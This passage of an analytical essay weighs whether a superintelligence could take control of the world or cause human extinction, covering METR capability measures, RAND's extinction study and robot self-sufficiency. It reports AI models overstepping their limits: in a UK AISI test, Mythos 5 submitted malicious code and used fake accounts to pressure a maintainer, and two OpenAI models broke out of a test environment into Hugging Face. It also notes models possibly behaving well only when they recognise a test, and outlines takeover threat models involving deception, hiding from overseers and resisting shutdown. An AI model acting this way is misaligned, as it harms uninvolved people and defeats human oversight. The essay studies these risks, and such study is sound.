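The two sides in chess also start with equal forces. A program that began without its queen would usually lose to a grandmaster, so a large enough material advantage can outweigh much greater skill. People would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the computers the AI runs on. Unlike chess players, they could also inspect the AI beforehand or decline to build it.

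But an open world also helps the stronger side, because it can invent things that change what is possible. The cavalry example shows this, so it fits the argument better than chess, where a program cannot invent a new piece. Still, the modern army's weapons took two centuries of mining, manufacturing and failed prototypes, and a military genius in 1825 could not have skipped that work by being cleverer. Much of the disagreement about feasibility is over how much of such work a superintelligence could skip.

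### Capability is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor generalize that doubt. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have gained vastly more of it over the past few thousand years with much the same brains, because they built tools and institutions. On this view, testing an AI system's intelligence reveals little about the effects it could have unless we also know what it has access to and who can overrule it.

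*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's paper, explains that they think people can block the path to loss of control at the step from capability to power, through institutions, incentives and regulation. Those who fear superintelligence treat more capable models as almost automatically more powerful, so they concentrate on how to keep control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that step to be slow. In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products that use it and from the spread of those products through society, and he stresses the big gap between models and products.

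According to the essay itself, the gap probably won't protect anyone for long, because the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China push people to remove whatever slows adoption. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that dangerous industries adopt new tools slowly, but argues that the two authors still understate AI's impact. A more direct problem is that all of this concerns power that people hand over, while Yudkowsky, Soares and Karnofsky worry about power that AI systems take without permission. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't make that harder, though good computer security would.

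Time and materials limit any planner, including one that nobody controls. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on things that thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for a culture to grow or a factory to be built, and that an AI does the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)

If w is 20% and the AI thinks a thousand times faster than people, the project goes only about five times faster. No amount of intelligence can raise that factor above five while w stays at 20%. But w may fall, because a better scientist can often choose a more informative experiment or run several at once. People disagree about how far a superintelligence could reduce the waiting.

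Some evidence comes from AI research, where METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much the developer Anthropic's own models were speeding up its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

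By the formula above, if AI labour caused a doubling by itself, w was at most 50% for this kind of work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments was already holding research back severely. He thinks a shortage could still do so later. AI research is also a favourable case, because its experiments run on computers. A project that needs living cells or new machinery could have a much higher w.

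### Serious risk without near-certainty

Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could probably defeat humanity. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1% to 40% as an example of what he means. One reviewer of the book arrived at 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, from these figures, each assuming the ones above it:

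| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to make them safe | 30% |
| Better methods fail too | 30% |
| No alarming near miss leads people to shut them down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Raising feasibility, the last row, to 100% would move the total only from 2.6% to 3.2%, so this critic disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares almost entirely about the other rows. They would probably reply, as in the last section, that long chains of steps lower estimates and that the steps share causes. Still, they need high values in every row to reach near-certainty, since giving 90% to each of five steps yields only 59%.

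*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concedes even more, accepting that a superintelligence would probably be misaligned and that people would have little chance of protecting themselves. It still denies that catastrophe must follow. It starts with a world in which people can punish the AI, then considers cases where their position is progressively weaker. In one, the AI is too strong to punish but has to compete with rival AI systems for what people produce. In the bleakest, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity. The idea is that a strong party may gain more from a weak one alive than dead, as rulers often have from their subjects. This argument concerns whether the AI would choose to cause a catastrophe and doesn't address whether it could. It also depends on human output being worth something to the AI, which would no longer be true if machines could do all the work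 themselves. A later section takes up that possibility.

Nobody has a good theory of what a superintelligence could do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether, and when, anyone can predict what such a system will be able to do. It also leaves open whether AI's tendency to be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others is fundamental or just a result of comparing machines with people. A system that was superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at judging people's reactions would be a much less formidable opponent than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

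### How capable are present systems?

The most widely used measure of AI progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may finish them much faster. The time horizon doesn't measure performance on kinds of work outside the tests.

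In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing roughly eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's old set of tasks, so METR needed new ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

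Statisticians and hobbyists have checked the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, that shift equals only about five months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

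A bigger worry is whether the tests resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is widening. Models also lag on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models have still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for recent ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

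Karnofsky's argument assumes AI that can do anything a person could do from a computer. The horizons show fast progress towards that on work with checkable answers, and less progress on other work. They don't measure whether an AI could carry out a plan against people who resist. Suppose a plan needs ten tasks in a row, each as long as the model's horizon, so that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. With one attempt at each task, the model has a 0.1% chance of completing all ten, and with up to three attempts at each it has a 26% chance. An AI might not get another attempt if its failure alerts someone, and no one is trying to catch the models in METR's tests.

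In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. As Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) puts the total across several models at 10 of 122 runs. The institute acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled these actions.

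In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

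The incident weakens the common reassurance that AI systems will stay within the limits people set unless somebody tells them to break out. Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task and showed no sign of a plan against humanity, but it used unauthorised means against people who had no part in the test. The incident is much weaker evidence that such a system could cause a catastrophe. The attempt failed against one maintainer, in conditions the testers had made unusually permissive, and any harm it might have done would have fallen far short of a million deaths.

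Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models are better trained or because they more often recognise a test. If they are recognising the test, their good behaviour in it is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

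## Could an AI cause human extinction by known means?

Tests of current models reveal little about whether a future one could kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND therefore started with means of mass destruction that people already understand and asked what an AI would need to use them to wipe out humanity.

Vermeer and his colleagues began as sceptics. He writes in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom. The team also thought that forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100, which often fall between 0 and 10%, were of little use to policymakers. They chose instead a hypothesis they could try to refute, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They expected it to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely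 spread.

One sound scenario would refute this hypothesis, but ruling out even a hundred would not prove it. The word "conclusively" makes it harder to refute, because a scenario that only might work doesn't count against it. The team also counted only complete extinction, and asked only whether an attempt could succeed.

Extinction should be treated separately from other catastrophes because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, even an unprecedented global disaster does not automatically kill everyone. People live far apart and in different circumstances, and some may adapt. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain how the disaster would start and why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail.

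### Nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering

The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential. For climate change, they looked mainly at malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to do harm.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch every warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by smoke that blocks sunlight). This finding depends on the size of the arsenals, so it would hold even for a much more intelligent AI with the same weapons.

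The team also concluded that an AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons at all, because the command systems have strict safeguards. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), they added that this could change if governments bring AI models into the decision chain or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

A commission of the medical journal The Lancet seems to take a darker view of nuclear war than RAND does. In October 2026 it warned that nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100, as Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports. 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, explains that these were the only two of 17 threats in the commission's extinction tier, and that the 35 experts thought both unlikely. They left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as too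 improbable this century, so the tier reflects likelihood as well as feasibility. They also estimated that a nuclear conflict would kill about 133 million people, less than 2% of humanity. The disagreement with RAND is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest. The commission thinks famine after a nuclear war could in an extreme case kill everyone, while Vermeer thinks it probably would not.

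RAND's team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out. Natural plagues have always left survivors, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand people. A designed disease might be far deadlier, but some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach those people too, with the help of robots or human accomplices, while society was breaking down.

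The Lancet commission also singled out biological weapons as the only route from AI misuse to extinction. According to 凤凰网, it estimated that malicious use of AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, close to its figure for obesity. If eight billion people each lost 30 healthy years, the total would be 240 billion. The commission's estimate must therefore describe either a disaster much smaller than extinction or an extinction weighted by a low probability.

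Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. Deliberate heating on a much larger scale might leave none, and then even isolated people would die. The team called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, gives some support to the idea that the environment could become too hostile for any human. It notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans had they happened now.

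But the team could not say what an AI would contribute. The project would need large-scale industrial production hidden from the rest of the world, and people might attempt that (and fail) with or without AI. This is the study's clearest route to extinction, but AI's role is less clear here than in the other routes. It is therefore strong evidence against the idea that humans are too adaptable to die out, but only weak evidence that AI would kill them.

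The team judged each of the three means separately. They acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several, so that no single one had to kill everybody. They also warned that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a disaster leaves a small population that needs 50 years to recover and has a 2% chance of dying out in each of those years. Its chance of surviving all 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so extinction would be more likely than not.

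### Four things the AI would need

The team drew four requirements from the three cases and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction. It would need control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and hide its actions for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating without human support, because its power supply and computers would almost certainly shut down before the last people died. The next section covers the debate about this last requirement.

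The objective is an odd item on the list, because the team had set aside the question of what an AI would want. In the first section's formula, the objective is part of the chance that somebody tries, while the other three requirements concern whether an attempt could work.

It is also too narrow. An AI could make the Earth uninhabitable in pursuit of another goal, as in the thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paper clip factories. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a similar ending in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. That AI could cause extinction without aiming for it, by pursuing its goal regardless of who dies. Vermeer's claim that none of his scenarios could happen by accident still holds for a malfunction that people could notice and correct, but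 it doesn't rule out an AI that knowingly kills everyone as a side effect.

People could also supply some of what an AI lacks. ABC News reports that in RAND's pathogen scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack. A group that wanted to end humanity would supply the goal and the physical labor itself, and AI would add to the risk to the extent that it improved the group's chances.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to, since developers want more autonomous systems and have already seen models scheme and deceive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 assessment, did not think current systems could cause a loss of control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world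 systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities match items on RAND's list.

Models have begun to show some of these capabilities on a small scale. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. As evidence about feasibility, the incident shows that models can break into computers belonging to others. This is more limited than Klare's conclusion that AI will pursue its own interests. The two models controlled no weapons or factories, and people powered and maintained the machines they ran on throughout.

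### Why a slow threat is easier to stop

An AI would need to stay hidden because the means that might kill everyone are slow, which would give people time to discover the plan, stop it or protect themselves. Nuclear weapons act within hours but, according to RAND's analysis, would leave survivors. Heating the planet would first require a long period of manufacturing. A pandemic would have to spread, and the AI would then have to try to reach isolated groups.

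The longer a secret project runs, the more likely people are to discover it. If they have a 20% chance of uncovering it each year, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is about 60%. A long plan therefore poses fairly little danger to humanity if people are watching for it, but much more if the AI is very good at hiding.

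Kraus suggests ways to raise the chance of discovery, such as having cheap, fast AI models continuously check a more powerful system's writing and memory for signs of malice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody ever suspects that an autonomous AI is responsible. Kraus doubts that the AI would escape suspicion.

People might discover a slow threat too late to stop it. In RAND's geoengineering case, the warming would persist for centuries, so most of the chance to prevent it would come before the gases were released, when there might be little to see. The argument that a slow threat gives people time to respond also assumes that they still have the power to act on what they discover.

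### RAND's case against halting AI

In Scientific American, Vermeer argues against halting AI development to prevent extinction. He says a halt makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they in fact care a great deal. He would not give up those benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would reduce the risk of extinction from any cause: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on chemicals that heat the planet, and better monitoring for pandemics. He also argues that even people who doubt AI could cause extinction should support AI safety research, because it also reduces lesser and more certain harms.

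Those measures are sensible whether or not AI is dangerous. But the study cannot support the case against halting, because it did not estimate the probability of extinction or the value of AI's benefits. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. A delay to medical advances could also lead to millions of deaths. An uncertain risk can be high, so calling the catastrophe "highly uncertain" doesn't show which loss of life would be larger.

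There are also options between halting AI completely and not halting it at all. In September 2026, according to Klare, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a pause on data centres and an agreement with China to ban superintelligent AI. Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, had introduced a Kill Switch Act, which would require the biggest companies to be able to disable a reckless system quickly. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". A ban on superintelligence would preserve the benefits of existing AI. A working shutdown mechanism would preserve nearly all of them too, and would make it harder for an AI to keep running, which RAND lists among the requirements for causing extinction. Vermeer's objection is therefore much weaker against proposals like these than against stopping AI altogether.

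### Are three means enough?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, published a reply a month after RAND's study. The group objected that Vermeer and his colleagues gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It said they were in effect trying to predict what something much cleverer than themselves would do. It called RAND's main finding, that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, "vastly overconfident".

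A commenter on the Observatory's post answered that nobody can reason as a superhuman AI would, but that such an AI would still have only a limited set of tools. On this view, critics should first name a strategy that RAND missed. This is reasonable, because otherwise critics could dismiss any obstacle by saying that a more capable AI would get around it, as the last section described.

Critics have had difficulty describing a concrete alternative to the three means RAND studied. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News reports. Yudkowsky and Soares did describe a complete scenario, in which an AI escapes its developers' control and starts a pandemic, one of RAND's three means. The AI later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, which nobody has built.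 Kraus accepts that a superintelligence could speed up research greatly, but doubts that inventing such machines would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. The feasibility of this alternative is even harder to judge than that of the means RAND studied.

It is reasonable to demand a description from anyone who claims that a particular new method would work, but not from someone who claims only, and correctly, that three failed methods don't rule out a fourth. An unsuccessful search is strong evidence only if it was likely to succeed (see the section on how arguments are built). This search covered three means and was done by people who assumed no major new inventions, so it was not very likely to find whatever a superintelligence might. Vermeer's general conclusion that extinction would be very hard therefore goes further than his cases support. His verdicts on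 the individual means are much better supported, and the one on nuclear weapons is the hardest to overturn.

One way around the problem is to look for signs of danger that don't depend on guessing what method an AI would use. Moon, one of RAND's three authors, has since worked on this. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. The indicators are meant to illustrate an approach, so they don't yet show whether extinction is feasible.

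### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory also argues that RAND should have studied an AI takeover rather than human extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory expects that an AI in control would have all the time it needed to kill people, so it concludes that taking control is the real obstacle, and a much lower one than RAND measured. The AI might not need much force if it could manipulate what people believe, or steal money and hire them.

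The Dutch case is weaker than the ratio suggests. The ratio leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender, and the German army was already in the country and able to enforce its terms. An AI would need a similar force, one that people could neither switch off nor outlast, so RAND's requirement for control of physical systems applies here too. The Dutch also got their country back five years later. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as permanent only when no realistic way of restoring it remains. In 1940 there were still undefeated armies elsewhere, but there would be none if an AI took control of the whole world.

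The same commenter accused the Observatory of changing the question. The commenter argued that RAND had chosen to study techniques for killing everyone, and that losing control to an AI doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at that. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it.

Each is right about a different situation. The obstacles RAND identified apply to an AI that is trying to kill people who can still fight back. An AI that had already won would not need secrecy or speed, and it could have people maintain its computers until machines could do the work. So the four requirements are most useful as a list of what an AI would need before it gained control. They don't show how hard gaining control would be. RAND did not study that question, and one surrender in 1940 cannot establish the answer.

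### Catastrophes with survivors

RAND's reassuring findings apply only to extinction. Most of the obstacles it identified protect the last survivors, because people live in remote places, they isolate themselves, and somebody would have to keep hunting them after the power had failed. These obstacles would not prevent the first 800 million deaths, which would be enough to pass the third threshold in the first section. Two of the four requirements also would not apply to a catastrophe of that size. The AI would not need to keep running without people, because billions would still be alive, and nobody would have to want extinction.

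Nuclear war shows the difference between catastrophe and extinction most clearly. Vermeer calls it "cataclysmic" in the same passage in which he denies that it would kill everyone. The Observatory points out that the full RAND study treats two routes to AI-caused nuclear use as serious risks: deceiving the people with authority to launch, and gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Even without a hostile AI, a false warning that people believed might be enough to start a nuclear war, so Vermeer's point that extinction could not happen by accident does not rule out an accidental nuclear war.

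RAND's own experts have disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. In a panel discussion covered by The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Welburn and Kalra thought that AI did not currently pose an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to humans' resilience over millions of years. Boudreaux and Alstott thought that AI did threaten humanity's future, and noted that extinction is not the only catastrophic effect it could have. The record Kalra cites is evidence that some people will survive a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about how many, since humanity has also survived plagues and famines that killed a large share of the people they reached.

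## Could AI systems keep running without people?

An AI that killed everyone too early would lose the people who power and repair its machines, which is why RAND says an AI would have to be able to operate without human support to cause extinction. The argument applies even to a superintelligence, which would still need electricity. How much protection this dependence offers depends on how long AI will need people, and forecasters' estimates range from a few years to forever.

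### Why killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replies that the AI would lose such a conflict too, because it depends on people to keep running. People run the grid that powers data centres, and its parts break and need replacing. The graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI runs on last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created. A few key companies handle each step, in different parts of the world, and much of their know-how exists only in engineers' heads.

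Without people, an AI would run only until something essential failed. Its chips might last for years more, but they would be useless once the power stations stopped.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but says the AI could not be confident of this without practice. Most people are physically able to do a skilled trade, but they still have to learn it. Suppose keeping the supply chain going takes 100 separate skills, and the AI has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right untested. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It could retry the failures, because nobody would be left to interfere, but only until its power or spare parts ran out.

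The AI could also practise running without people beforehand. AI Impacts replies that people would notice, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than whether it is lying about its goals, which is hard. This reply works only if such practice would look suspicious. If companies hand chip-making to AI to save money, the AI will practise openly by doing its job.

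An AI that depended on skilled workers could try to persuade or force them to keep working until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, selected group, because there are so many of these workers and they live all over the world. But most of them would only have to keep doing their current jobs, so this argument gives little reassurance about an AI that rules over its workers and leaves them alive.

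Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI to kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which give it a reason to gather resources and remove rivals. An AI has to survive to pursue such goals, and without them it has less reason to kill. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts agrees that an AI might do the same. An AI might also destroy itself by mistake, because a system that misjudges its situation, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AISI incident, could also overrate its ability to keep running without people.

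One reader complained that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

### What would count as self-sufficient?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks when an AI population could become self-sufficient, a question forecasters can answer with a date. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the physical systems the software depends on: chips, power plants, factories, mines, and robots to operate them all. It has to maintain and expand these systems. An AI that only aimed to outlive humanity would need less growth, so it might be able to survive killing everyone somewhat before AI is self-sufficient by Cotra's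 definition.

Ability alone does not meet the definition. If people still ran all the power stations, an AI that could run one might not be able to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers this an advantage, because forecasters must then say how quickly industry will adopt the technology. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

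In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that every major part of the economy would still produce nothing without people, as has always been the case. Tractors and harvesters make farmers far more productive, but they can't farm without them. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could first produce anything in a sector, however slowly. She thinks AI research may be very near that point, and that AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants, would reach it later. Adequacy may be hard to spot when it arrives, because nobody would hand a whole sector to machines that could barely run it.

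Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed with her publicly, and the two debated it in an interview with Clara Collier. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave these forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | more than 50% | very unlikely |
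| Within 20 years | no figure given | less than 10% |
| Median | under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | no figure given | 10–20% |

Lee's doubts come largely from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he tried a wheeled delivery robot made by Starship that carried lunches across a university campus, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but delivery robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee says Waymo's driverless taxis handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

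In her forecast, Cotra assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent along the way. If general intelligence can speed up the slow engineering that Lee describes, his examples are a poor guide to the next ten years.

### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Factories now make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is that the AI controlling them is not good enough, as was the case with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to a fragile object, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Robot bodies also have to be cheap and durable. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour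 or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from cuts.

Evidence from 2026 supports both views. Reuters interviewed half a dozen executives and researchers for *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). They said that Chinese companies build excellent hardware but that the robots lack the intelligence for general work. At a training centre in Liuzhou, people wearing headsets steer robots through simple tasks to produce data the robots can learn from. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. This fits Cotra's view that the bottleneck is the robots' intelligence.

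Tesla's difficulties fit Lee's better. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk now expects to deliver the company's Optimus robot to outside customers around the end of 2027. Both the AI and the hands still need work. The fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and Tesla also has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that output had risen roughly tenfold in a few months, but the company still struggled to make the robots reliably.

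Some robots are doing useful factory work. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials in clothing factories, where robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate for one type of product and cloth. Another maker's robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer. But these jobs are narrow, and Aitu's general manager says humanoids are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

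High success rates on single jobs can overstate how well production would run unattended. If a garment had to pass through 20 steps, each with a 97% success rate, and nobody corrected mistakes, only 54% of garments would come out right. A staffed factory can accept a 3% failure rate because workers fix problems such as dropped cloth. Lee expects most automation to follow this pattern, with a cheap, specialised robot bolted to the floor doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest. Production can then grow enormously and still depend on people.

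Robots have an advantage over human apprentices because what one robot learns can be passed to the rest. In one deployment, Agibot, the largest Chinese maker by some counts, needed about four months to get its first workstation running but only one or two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The last 1% of a task may take years to automate, but once someone has automated it for one factory, similar factories could follow quickly.

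### How fast could robots multiply?

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) puts the worldwide total at about 19,100, while Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports nearly 25,000. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). All three sources show very fast growth. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's shipments in the whole of 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

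Rapid growth in robot production may not last. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that output doubled every six months up to 2025, when it reached about 16,000 robots. They think this trend is probably anomalous, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, similarly finds that production has outpaced proven demand.

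Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if humanoids became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Hands with more joints would need more reducers, so making hands more dexterous could make robots harder to mass-produce.

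Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said that manufacturing costs become predictable then, but repair costs don't. To see roughly how much durability matters, suppose the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026, output doubles every year, and the AI needs ten million of them. If the robots last for many years, the total passes ten million in 2033, well within Cotra's ten years. If each one works for only a week and nobody can repair it, only about 1/52 of the year's output is working at any time, and that number doesn't reach ten million until 2040.

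Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express the same point as a threshold. They separate robots that human-run industry makes, which is how production works today, from a hypothetical future in which robots do much of the work of making more robots. In that future the robot population can feed its own growth only if

(r ÷ δ) × exp(K × a) > 1

where r is the number of new robots that each robot's work yields per year, δ is the share of robots that wear out per year, a is the number of robots in billions, and K is how strongly each robot's productivity changes as the population grows. While there are few robots, the exponential is close to one, and the condition is simply that each robot must help make more than one replacement before it wears out. A robot that lasts five years and yields a tenth of a new one each year replaces only half of itself.

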